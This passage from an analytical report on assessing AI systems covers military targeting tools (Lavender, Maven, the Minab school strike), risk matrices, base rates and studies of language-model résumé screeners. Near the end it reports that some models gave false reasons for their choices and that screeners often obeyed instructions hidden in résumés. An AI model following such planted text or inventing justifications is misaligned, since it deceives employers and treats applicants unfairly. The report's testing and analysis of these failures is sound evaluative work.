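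At one stage the system had marked 37,000 people as potential targets, a figure that Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) repeats. Abraham's sources said that early in the war, intelligence staff hand-checked a random sample of several hundred names and judged about 90 per cent of them correct. The army then allowed officers to use the lists widely.

If 10 per cent of 37,000 names were wrong, the system had marked about 3,700 people by mistake. This estimate is rough because the number of names changed whenever the army changed the score it required. Being marked also did not necessarily mean being attacked. The error rate depends on how the staff who checked the sample defined a militant and on how good their own intelligence was. The sources said the system had wrongly marked police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared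 a militant's name, and people using a phone that a militant once owned.

One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval." At that pace, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about five 40-hour weeks. Abraham's sources said the check was mainly meant to confirm that the target was a man. It could catch the error if a phone had passed to a woman, but not if the system had wrongly flagged a male police officer or a man who shared a militant's name.

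The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. *The Guardian* later reported on a 2023 lecture in which an Israeli intelligence colonel described software that ranked people by their resemblance to known Hamas members. The lecture supports the officers' account of the scoring, but not their figures for the error rate or the review time, which no published inquiry has tested. Even with a rule that analysts must check each target, officers could have spent only 20 seconds doing so.

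### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. The strike came at around 10:45 a.m., according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), while children were in class.

The evidence that the United States carried out the attack is strong, although Washington has not formally accepted responsibility. Investigators identified the weapon as a Tomahawk, which only the United States fired in that war (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). By 11 March, a preliminary US assessment had found American forces at fault, an American official told NPR (Michigan Public, 2026). In May, Admiral Cooper, the US commander, told a congressional committee that the attack "correlated" with an American strike. President Trump said in June that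 "nobody did that on purpose."

The school had once been part of a military compound. Satellite images from 2013 show it on the same site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base, and images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The US did not update its record of the site to reflect the change. In March, Ali and Stewart (2026), in *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data*, were among the first to report that old data might explain the strike.

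The *Los Angeles Times* reported that an American analyst had flagged the change in 2019, using a digital intelligence tool not connected to the official target database, and that the note never reached commanders. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises the investigation, adds that staff reviewed the building several times but never updated its entry. The imagery used for the strike was seven years old, according to the *New York Times*.

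The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in information. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never been linked to MIDB, so an analyst can correct a record in one database while the record that matters, in another, stays unchanged. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised long-standing deficiencies in the system.

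Intelligence priorities may have made matters worse. The old record described a naval facility, and the Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees the database, had historically paid more attention to Iran's missiles than to its navy, according to a March article by The New York Times (2026). When the war began and the president made Iran's navy a priority, a site that few people had cared about could suddenly become important.

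US procedures included several chances to catch the old record. One was target vetting, in which intelligence staff check the accuracy of the information behind a target. Vetting is optional, and it is unclear whether Central Command asked for it. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that skipping this step on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a neglected career and said he could barely find people to fill posts in 2017.

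Three sources told CNN in July that the Pentagon's target-development platform repeatedly warned users that information on Iranian sites was out of date and needed rechecking. Senior commanders approved the targets anyway, and two of the sources said they did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war, according to the CNN report on KEYT. If this is accurate, the commanders knew they were relying on old information, even if they did not know one of the targets was a school.

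The usual recheck just before a strike was another chance to catch the error. Albergotti reported that a reviewer who noticed something odd could ask for computer-vision software to compare old and new satellite images. But a reviewer who saw only the old information had little reason to ask. This is an example of common-cause failure, in which a single fault defeats several safeguards. Another reviewer would have helped little unless they used a different source. An internet search would have been enough, since even Iranian business listings included the school.

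Specialists in preventing civilian harm might have made such a search, but they did not assess the site. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that Bloomberg linked their absence to staff cuts and to decisions that had reduced their role.

The evidence for these lapses is uneven. Several news organisations independently reported the outdated record, and a letter of 24 July from the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026) also attributes it to US officials. Reports of the 2019 note and the overridden warnings come from press investigations with unnamed sources. Nobody has published the target file, which would show what each reviewer saw.

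#### The death toll

Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. The highest comes from Iranian state media figures of 168 children and 14 teachers. A CNN article carried by KSL, *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, also used 182.

| Who gave the count | Deaths | Details | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPR, March 2026 | At least 165 | Civilians, many of them children | Michigan Public |
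| Press report, March 2026 | At least 175 | Includes scores of primary-school children | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 children and 14 teachers | The New Arab |
| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | Includes 120 schoolchildren, 26 teachers and 7 parents | Shalev |
| UN communication, July 2026 | At least 168 | Not a final count | EconoTimes |
| UN fact-finding mission, September 2026 | 157 | Includes 123 children | EconoTimes |

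The figure of 168 is the number of child deaths in one source and the minimum number of total deaths in another, which may partly explain why the counts differ. The UN mission's count is probably the best available. It is close to the prosecutor's, though both may rely on some of the same records.

#### The inquiries

The UN mission that the Human Rights Council set up in 2022 to investigate abuses in Iran published its findings on the strike in September. It found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime. *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (Lotz, 2026) reports the mission's conclusion that the US had failed "to do everything feasible to verify" that the target "was a military objective". "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The mission had asked the US for information and received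 no reply. Human Rights Watch had already argued in March, in *Iran* (2026), that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

The Pentagon has not released the findings of its own inquiry, which would answer more of the technical questions. An official told the Associated Press that US forces had evidence almost immediately that a school had been hit (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). One of CNN's sources said that officials understood within days how the mistake had happened. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

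Bloomberg reported on 15 October that senior officials planned to delay publishing the investigation's results until after the November midterm elections. Five days later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the investigation was continuing and the results would come out "when the time comes", according to the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti (2026). In early December, after the elections, there was still no sign of a published report.

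### What part AI played at Minab

By 11 March, investigators had examined whether AI models or other data-processing software were to blame for the mistake, according to the New York Times, which did not report their answer.

A week later, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that humans were at fault for failing to notice changes in the images or update the record. The compound was a fixed site, and the military mainly used AI for other kinds of targets. They said better software might have prevented the strike by comparing old pictures with new ones.

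Bloomberg's investigation in September suggested that Maven had played a larger role. People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that the old record still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that Maven recommended the site as a target for the first day of attacks. They also said that some Central Command staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. That would be automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking.

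In both accounts, the error began with a record that people had failed to correct. The accounts differ on whether Maven made the strike more likely. If the school was already on a list of approved targets, commanders might have attacked it without help from software. Kaine's letter supports this possibility, because it refers to preselected lists and places the school among "verified targets". But a list built up over decades contains far more sites than anyone can hit in a day, so a person or a system has to choose among them. If Maven moved the school towards the top, it contributed to the strike even though it did not create the record.

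The software's speed could also have contributed. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven cut the time needed to prepare a proposed target list from hours to minutes. Staff could have spent the saved time looking at recent images of each site, or approving more sites. Commanders who want a large number of targets on the first day may use a faster tool to check each site less, though the tool doesn't force them to.

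CNN's account, in which people overrode a machine's warnings, suggests almost the opposite human error from Bloomberg's, in which they accepted its recommendation too readily. Both may have happened, since staff who have seen the same alert on hundreds of old entries may stop reading it while still relying on the list. The two errors need different remedies, because more scepticism about software would not have helped a commander who overrode a correct alert. However, a rule that blocked any target with an expired record until someone rechecked it would have worked in either case.

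Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. This is probably true but settles little, because Maven only makes recommendations and Bloomberg never reported that the software ordered the attack. The important questions are what Maven showed that person, including the site's rank, the age of the image and any alert, and how long the person spent on it. The Pentagon presumably has logs that could answer at least some of these questions.

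Even if Maven processed the record as Palantir designed it to, an assessor would have to count a recommendation to attack a school as a failure of the whole system, which includes its databases and the people who maintain them.

Some published accounts sound more certain about the cause than the evidence allows. Albergotti writes that the initial suspicion of AI "turned out to be wrong", under a headline that blames humans instead, although the Pentagon had published nothing. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's model Claude, as part of Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but the New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets.

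These differences carry over into databases of AI incidents, because the AI Incident Database and the monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development both draw mainly on news reports. An editor who classified Minab from Albergotti's article would list the cause as human error or leave the case out, while one who used Bloomberg's might list it as excessive trust in AI. Either entry would present a disputed cause as settled, and anyone who counted entries by cause would then count it as established. For now the accurate label is "outdated record, AI contribution disputed".

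### What reviews after a strike leave out

In the Minab, Vincennes and Tornado cases, information that could have prevented the deaths existed but did not reach the person deciding, or reached them in a form they could not use in time. If Abraham's sources are right, Lavender is different because the army knew the approximate error rate and accepted it. Engineers can connect a database or redesign a display, but better software will not necessarily change an army's policy of tolerating one wrong name in ten.

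Investigators can't tell which kind of failure occurred without examining the software, which US reviews of civilian deaths have generally not done. Airwars examined hundreds of these reviews and drew on more than 1,000 that the military released to the *New York Times* in 2022. The reviews mainly assess whether civilians were harmed, and Airwars found that they had not explored the technology used to select the target. The Minab inquiry may be an exception because its investigators considered AI, but its findings remain secret.

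The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, shows how little such a review can reveal. A US strike killed him in Iraq in February 2024 when it hit a parked car a few metres away. The strike was part of an operation against more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, said that month that computer vision had helped to identify targets. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian and sent his family a letter of condolence.

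When Airwars and *The Independent* asked whether AI had contributed to the error, a military spokesperson first said that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process." The spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. The second answer greatly weakens the first, since investigators may find no indication of AI simply because nobody recorded its use.

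In a 2019 strike in Syria, by contrast, the software may have been right. US special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi when Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, according to Shabibi, who draws on Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat. Barakat said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

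Maven correctly detected a vehicle. If Barakat's account is true, the fatal mistake was treating the vehicle as hostile. A test that scored only detections would count this case as a success. Maven's part in the attack became public seven years later, too late for the original reviewers to consider whether a sudden alert had made the vehicle seem more threatening than it was.

The same lack of records makes it hard to tell whether AI has changed the overall number of civilian deaths. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, The Intercept, 2026) analyzes early strikes in Somalia. Maven arrived there in December 2017, but the Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia that March, and more strikes under looser rules could have raised the death toll even without Maven. The analysis does undercut claims that Maven made the campaign safer.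 To determine whether Maven contributed to the rise, researchers would need to know which strikes used it, and the Pentagon keeps that information classified.

Fogarty could separate what Aegis measured from what the crew believed because the ship had recorded the data. An equivalent record for Maven would include each recommendation, the sources and dates behind it, the alerts on the screen, and how long the user took to approve it. Reviewers would need access to that record after every strike that may have harmed civilians, even when the software appeared to work.

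## Setting the task, the conditions and the tolerable failure rate

An assessor first writes down what the system must do, for whom, with which data, and what counts as a failure. The wording can determine whether an output counts as correct. For example, Maven's alleged recommendation of the Minab school may have been correct if its task was only to rank the sites in a database, but it was a failure if the sites had to be military on the day of the attack.

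### From a vague aim to a testable requirement

Nobody can test whether software will "find strong candidates", because two managers can disagree about who is strong. "Identify military objectives" is even harder to test, because under the laws of war, whether a building is a military objective depends partly on how people use it and on what an attack would gain, and a satellite image may show neither. The assessor has to pick out the part of the aim that software can do and people can check, and assign the rest to a named person. The table shows this division for two invented systems.

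| Part of the requirement | "Find strong candidates" | "Identify military objectives" |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Pass on applicants who can do night-shift forklift work | Mark towed guns and missile launchers; a named officer decides whether each is a lawful target |
| User | A trained recruiter with up to 60 applications a day | A trained analyst with up to 40 detections an hour |
| Data | Applications in English, in common file formats | Daytime satellite images of open terrain, less than 48 hours old |
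| False alarm | Passing on someone who would fail a driving test | Marking a civilian vehicle |
| Miss | Rejecting someone who would pass it | Overlooking a gun that an expert can see |
| Tolerable rates | 20 in 100 unsuitable applicants passed on; 5 in 100 suitable ones rejected | 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles marked; 10 in 100 guns missed |
| Other cases | Go to a recruiter without a score | Go to an analyst without a label |

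An employer defines the task with a job analysis, in which someone watches or interviews people doing the work, lists what they do, and decides which skills a new hire needs on the first day. For the forklift job, the list might include safe driving and reading delivery notes, but not writing a polished covering letter. The analysis also gives the employer a reason to drop rules unrelated to the work, such as a ban on gaps in employment.

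US employers also have a legal reason to do this. If plaintiffs prove that a hiring practice has a disparate impact by race or sex, the employer must show that the practice is job-related and a business necessity. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines on avoiding accidental discrimination. Withdrawing them would remove advice that employers rely on, but the requirement itself is set by statute, which only Congress can change.

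Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), officials set the required level of performance when they write a system's requirements, before operational testing. Developers then retrain the model until it reaches that level. The manual excludes generative AI, so it gives assessors no procedure for a language model like the one in Maven.

Some official requirements are still too vague to test. Pentagon policy requires that weapons let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Under the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), someone must turn that phrase into a testable hypothesis. For example, the hypothesis might be that officers working at the pace of a real operation reject at least 95 of 100 wrong targets that testers have planted. According to the guidebook,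 a requirement can also be testable in principle but not in practice. Small changes in conditions can greatly change an AI system's results, so a requirement that covers every climate and season may need more tests than is practical.

A precise number is little help if it measures the wrong thing. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) cites a former US intelligence analyst who said in a documentary that internal rules required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years, but that some records went years without review. Reviewers reportedly looked at the Minab building several times without correcting its entry, so the entry might have met a rule about the date of the last review and still been wrong. It would be better to require that a site's recorded use match its present use, which testers could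 check by comparing a random sample of records with recent images.

To find failures that a requirement should cover, Mutuel (2024), in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, starts with what each affected person could lose. In an example from a cancelled US Army helicopter programme, those people include commanders, aircrew, maintenance staff and noncombatants. Analysts then consider four ways in which each command in the system could cause harm:

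- nobody gives the command when it is needed
- someone gives it when it is unsafe
- it comes too early, too late or out of order
- it lasts too long or stops too soon.

The same method works in hiring if the command is "reject". A screener could fail to reject an unlicensed nurse or reject a licensed one. It could also reject a nurse before her references arrive, or keep rejecting her for a year after she has renewed a lapsed licence. Each error becomes a requirement and a test case. The method also finds harm that occurs when every part works as designed, as when Aegis reassigned the airliner's track number.

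### Combining severity and probability

The US military rates hazards with a matrix from *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), the Department of Defense's system safety standard. Catastrophic outcomes include a death or a loss of at least $10 million, and Critical ones include permanent partial disability. An injury is Marginal if it makes someone miss at least a day of work, and Negligible if it is less serious than that. The probabilities in the table are the standard's optional examples.

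| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (under 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

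An authorised official must accept a risk before the military exposes people to it, and a representative of the users must agree if the risk is Serious or High. Civilians who might be hit have no such representative. The matrix does not set a tolerable rate, but an assessor can derive one from the level of risk the official will accept.

The assessed risk depends heavily on whether the probability refers to a single strike or a whole campaign. Suppose one strike in 10,000 hits a civilian site by mistake. For a single strike, the hazard is Remote and the risk Serious. Over 13,000 strikes, roughly the scale of the Iran campaign, the chance of at least one such mistake is 73 per cent (1 − 0.9999^13,000), if the mistakes are independent. For the campaign, the hazard is therefore Frequent and the risk High. To keep the campaign's chance of a mistake below one in ten, a commander would need a rate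 of about one mistake in 123,000 strikes, which takes a very large number of tests to demonstrate.

The matrix is also coarse. It puts one death and 150 deaths in the same category. Over 13,000 strikes, its Remote level covers anything from a 1 per cent chance of a single mistake to about 13 mistakes. According to a 2005 presentation published by NDIA, a US defence industry association, a committee chose the numbers. The committee skipped from one in 1,000 to one in a million because it had too few levels to go in steps of ten. The one-in-a-million figure came from munitions work and had seemed almost unreachable.

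The 2012 standard did not define civilian harm. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) describes an amendment that added a definition and told programmes to identify requirements for reducing such harm. The plan behind the amendment gave examples of suitable features, including a way to abort a weapon's attack after launch. A tester can check that feature, unlike a general promise to protect civilians.

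The matrix suits software poorly because, according to the standard, the failure probability of a software function is "difficult at best" to determine. The standard therefore uses the software's degree of control instead. If software can kill and acts without anyone being able to intervene, developers must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth. If it only informs an operator's decision, they can skip analysing the design and code. Browne and Bailey similarly suggest that whether a 5 per cent error rate is tolerable may depend on whether the system controls a weapon or only makes recommendations.

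For a system that recommends targets, lighter checks make sense only if the operator has an independent way to catch its errors. At Minab, a reviewer who saw only the outdated record had no independent way to catch the error. Analysing code also reveals little about a neural network, whose behaviour depends mostly on what it learned from data. Another NDIA presentation noted in 2023 that the standard contained no guidance on machine learning. Mutuel lists AI among the topics planned for the next version of the standard.

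Hiring has no comparable standard matrix, but an employer can still weigh how bad an error is against how often it happens. A wrong rejection may do little harm to an applicant with other offers, but it can cost an unemployed applicant months of wages, and more if other employers use the same software and repeat the error. The employer usually loses much less, because it can hire someone else.

### How base rates change what an error rate means

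Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 50 are well qualified. A screener passes 90 per cent of the well-qualified applicants and wrongly passes 10 per cent of the others.

| Applicants | Advance | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 50 well qualified | 45 | 5 |
| 950 others | 95 | 855 |

Only 45 of the 140 people who advance (32 per cent) are well qualified. That may be fine if recruiters interview all 140, but if the employer hires from the list at random, about two in three hires will not be well qualified. Overall accuracy is misleading here, because the screener is right about 900 of the 1,000 applicants, while a program that rejected everyone would be right about 950.

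The employer could lower the pass mark. If this raised detection to 98 per cent and false alarms to 24 per cent, 49 good and 228 poor candidates would advance. The employer would keep four more good candidates but interview 133 more poor ones, about 33 for each extra good candidate. With one vacancy and 45 good candidates already on the list, it has little reason to do so. The four applicants would probably prefer the lower mark, so a requirement based only on the employer's costs will tend to allow too many misses.

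The general formula for the share of alarms that are true is:

(base rate × detection rate) ÷ (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

In air defence, a much better detector can do worse by this measure. Suppose a system detects 99 per cent of hostile objects and raises a false alarm for only 0.1 per cent of friendly aircraft. If there are 4,000 friendly aircraft for every hostile object, close to the ratio that Patriot units faced in Iraq, then there are 400,000 friendly aircraft for every 100 hostile objects. The system would raise 99 true alarms and 400 false ones, so about four in five alarms would be false.

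Better detection would barely help, since even a perfect detection rate would add only one true alarm. To make 99 per cent of alarms true, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from one in 1,000 to one in 400,000. But if there were only ten friendly aircraft for each hostile object, as there might be in a heavy attack, the original system would already reach 99 per cent. The requirement should therefore state the expected base rate, and a crew needs to know when that rate has changed.

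### Whether AI only has to beat people

An assessor can compare a system's error rate with an absolute standard, the present human process, or the best available alternative, and the choice can determine whether the system passes. In a hypothetical case, recruiters wrongly reject 30 per cent of capable applicants, an AI screener 20 per cent, and a short test of the actual work 12 per cent. The screener has a lower error rate than the recruiters but a higher one than the work test, and all three exceed an absolute limit of 10 per cent.

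An absolute limit on the failure rate protects people even when the present process is terrible, but it can keep that process in place by ruling out a better one that still exceeds the limit. For an organisation deciding what to buy, the right comparison is usually with the best alternative. That alternative need not involve AI, and at Minab it might have been an internet search.

Supporters of AI often prefer to compare a system's performance with that of people, and they have a good argument. People already make these decisions, sometimes badly, as the crew of the Vincennes did. If a system makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaces, refusing to use it because it isn't perfect means accepting more deaths or more unfairly rejected applicants.

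However, a lower error rate can still mean more errors if staff make more decisions. If they approve 50 targets a day and get 2 per cent wrong, they make one mistake a day. If software halves the error rate but raises the pace to 340 targets a day, they make 3.4. Judged by the error rate alone, the change would look like a clear gain. Some of the extra strikes may be worth their risk, so the comparison should also include what they achieve. Woodcock and Dorsey add that speed and scale leave people less time to check, which can raise the error rate.

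A system's mistakes may also harm different people than human mistakes do. Suppose there are 1,000 capable applicants, 200 of them over 50, and recruiters wrongly reject 10 per cent of each age group, or 100 people in all. Software wrongly rejects only 80, but 60 of them are over 50, so an older applicant's chance of wrongful rejection triples to 30 per cent. In war, a system might similarly prevent friendly-fire deaths while causing more civilian deaths. The assessor should still compare the system with humans, but for each group as well as in total.

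The main practical difficulty is that hardly anyone has measured the human process well. The Department of Defense guidebook calls human baselines "ill-defined" and explains why a requirement such as "detects targets as well as humans" is hard to establish. The requirement could refer to the best analyst or the average one, at peak performance or on a typical day. A system can match an analyst at the end of a night shift much more easily than the same analyst after a rest. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) similarly notes that sampling people of all ages and health conditions may set a lower bar for AI than testing only healthy, educated adults.

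Even a measured baseline may not show how often decisions are wrong. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a trial in which either two people or a person and an AI system evaluated bids for contracts. As in hiring, there were no known correct answers, so the researchers relied on measures such as consistency and agreement. Across 200 synthetic cases, the inconsistency rate was 0.2 per cent lower with AI, which the paper presents as no worse and slightly better. If each case counts once, the difference is less than half a case. Consistency also doesn't show that the decisions were right, because two evaluators who share a prejudice will agree. A fairer baseline would come from giving existing staff the same cases under their normal workload and checking their decisions against later evidence, where any exists.

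Comparing AI with people can also be the wrong test, since most of these systems work alongside people. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) proposes measuring how much safer the whole process becomes when AI is added. By that measure, software that is worse than people can still be useful. If a reviewer misses 10 per cent of outdated target records and a program misses 20 per cent, together they miss 2 per cent, provided their errors are independent and the reviewer acts on the program's warnings. If the program misses every record that the reviewer misses, it adds nothing. The calculation is different for software that proposes targets, because each mistaken proposal gives the reviewer another chance to approve an attack on the wrong building.

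## Testing a hiring screener for validity, consistency and bias

Employers almost never learn how rejected applicants would have done, so they lack most of the data needed to test a screener. If an employer hires 20 of 400 applicants, all 20 may do well even though the screener rejected 50 people who would have done better.

### Checking scores against later performance

Studies often fill this gap with something easier to measure. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) compared a scoring model from their employer, the vendor Eightfold, with nine general language models on about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs. They counted candidates as successful if they got an on-site interview, an offer or the job. Eightfold's model would rank a randomly chosen successful candidate above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one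 85 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for the best language models.

This measures how well software predicts recruiters' choices, not job performance. If the recruiters had seen Eightfold's score before choosing, the test would also have measured the score's influence on their choices. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) used a measure even further removed from job performance. Its résumés came without hiring decisions, so it treated the verdicts of three GPT models as the correct answers. A screener can do well on such a test by making the same mistakes as those models.

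Criterion validation, a better method from personnel psychology, compares scores with a later measure of the work itself, such as sales, errors or supervisors' ratings. In the most informative version, the employer scores every applicant, hides the scores from the people who hire, and compares them with the performance of those hired a year later. *Decision Traces* (2026) takes a similar approach, linking screening data on insurance agents to their later results. Its data complicate the usual finding that experience moderately predicts performance, at least where software infers experience from keywords.

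A cheaper version scores the current staff, but the employer has already selected them. If every forklift driver in a warehouse holds a licence, the staff data will show no link between licences and safe driving, because there are no unlicensed drivers to compare. Any prejudice in the supervisors' ratings also distorts the results of both versions.

An employer can estimate how many capable applicants its screener rejects by testing a random sample of the people it turned down. Suppose a screener rejects 2,000 people, the employer gives a random 100 of them a short work test, and 12 pass. The best estimate is that the screener rejected 240 capable people, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 140 to 400. The estimate's accuracy depends on how well the work test measures ability to do the job, and the estimate will be too low if the strongest applicants have already found jobs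 and decline the invitation.

### Pairs with a known better candidate

Outsiders rarely have records of how hires performed, so they need test cases with a known right answer. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), Castleman, Shen and colleagues built such cases from 186 real job descriptions. For each job, a language model listed the required and preferred qualifications and wrote a résumé that met exactly the requirements. It then made a weaker version by removing one, two or three required qualifications, and a stronger version by adding the same number of preferred ones. The stronger candidate in each pair has all the weaker one's qualifications and more, so a valid screener should always choose the stronger.

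The researchers also made pairs with the same qualifications but different wording and different signs of race and sex, such as a name or an award from a professional association. Here the right answer is to abstain. The share of unequal pairs in which a model picks the better candidate is its criterion validity, and the share of equal pairs in which it abstains is its discriminant validity. (Castleman and colleagues use the first term more loosely than psychologists do, since their test involves no job performance.)

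The table shows the results for all nine models. Where there are two figures, one is for résumés written by Claude and the other for résumés written by Gemini. The last column covers only software engineering jobs.

| Model | Better candidate chosen, one qualification apart | Better candidate chosen, three apart | Abstained on equal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 95% |
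| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% | 99% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 96–99% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73–84% | 95–99% | 75% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 91–95% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 96% |

The larger, newer models did well when candidates differed clearly, but all nine did worse on close pairs, which are probably common among applicants for a competitive job. Gemma 3 12B was good at identifying the better candidate, but when two candidates were equal, it still chose one 63 per cent of the time. It and other models sometimes gave false reasons, such as "better formatting" when the formatting was similar.

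For eight of the nine models, most errors on unequal pairs were abstentions. Llama 3.1 8B instead picked the weaker candidate in 65 per cent of its errors. GPT-5 was right in about 86 of every 100 close pairs. If its errors on close pairs split the same way as its errors overall, it abstained in about 13 and picked the weaker candidate in one. That is a good result if a recruiter reviews the 13 abstentions, but many products have to rank every candidate. Software that broke those ties at random would put the weaker candidate first in about eight of every 100 close pairs.

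Scores fell when the researchers started from real résumés posted anonymously on Reddit. For software engineering jobs, the share of correct choices dropped by an average of nine percentage points across the models, mostly because they abstained more often. GPT-5 fell from 94 to 87 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 from 97 to 92 per cent. Even these résumé pairs leave out the hardest decisions, in which one applicant has more experience and another has a better certificate. The test can therefore identify screeners that are unfit for the job, but a screener that passes may still choose badly.

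The nine models date from 2024 and 2025. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) used the same approach on four open models, most of them newer: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers made 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India, and 15 experts in the relevant fields checked the materials. When asked for a checklist of qualifications, all four models reliably noticed an added one, but the share of missing requirements they caught ranged from 26 per cent for MiniMax-M3 to 87 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An employer hiring nurses could not rely on even DeepSeek-V4-Pro to catch a missing licence.

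### Whether the same applicant gets the same answer

The form of the question can change the result. Roy and colleagues asked for the same judgement in several formats, including a yes-or-no decision, a score out of 100 and a comparison between candidates. Scores revealed differences that yes-or-no answers did not. For a backend software engineering job, MiniMax-M3 gave the basic résumé an average score of 72. Removing three required qualifications lowered the average to 59.5, and adding three preferred ones raised it to 81.2. When asked for a yes-or-no decision, the model shortlisted every version every time.

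The same score means different things depending on the model. The researchers looked for the pass mark that best matched each model's own yes-or-no decisions, and it ranged from 53 to 73. An employer that changes its model but keeps a pass mark of 70 may therefore unintentionally change who passes.

The models' judgments were least stable when they compared résumés. All four models picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. When it came first, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked it less than half the time. Given four résumés, the models were most likely to choose the best one if it came last. An employer can partly correct for this by running each comparison in both orders and sending it to a recruiter if the results differ.

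Rewording a résumé can affect screening as much as changing the order in which résumés are presented. Chen and Xiao (2026) studied rewording in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*. They invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and used five versions of each résumé: the original, a wordier version, one in paragraphs instead of bullet points, one with AI-polished prose, and one with the kind of garbling that occurs when software extracts text from a file. An automatic check removed versions that changed the facts. The models scored each résumé separately, and the researchers then compared the scores of pairs of candidates for the same job.

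Altering the presentation changed the outcome of 28.5 to 45.6 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model. The most accurate model, Llama 3.1 8B, ranked the better candidate higher 78 per cent of the time, but the outcome changed in 30 per cent of its comparisons.

These figures somewhat overstate the harm. About a fifth of the comparisons were between equally qualified candidates, for whom a change matters less, and going from a tie to a narrow lead also counted as a change. The models were small and mostly from 2024, so the rates may not apply to the best current models. Two old-fashioned keyword-matching programs were consistent, changing their result in only 4 to 5 per cent of comparisons, but they were not valid, because they ranked the better candidate higher less than half the time.

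The wording of the employer's own instructions can have a similar effect. In the study by Castleman and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 abstained on 95 per cent of equal pairs with the original instructions and on 72 per cent after a language model had rephrased the instructions. A test result therefore applies only to the model and instructions tested, and an employer that edits the prompt needs to repeat the test.

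### Instructions hidden in résumés

Some applicants add text meant for the screening software to their résumés, where a recruiter may never notice it. Roy and colleagues tested whether such text could change a decision. Without protection, three of their four models often followed it, with compliance reaching about 96 per cent.

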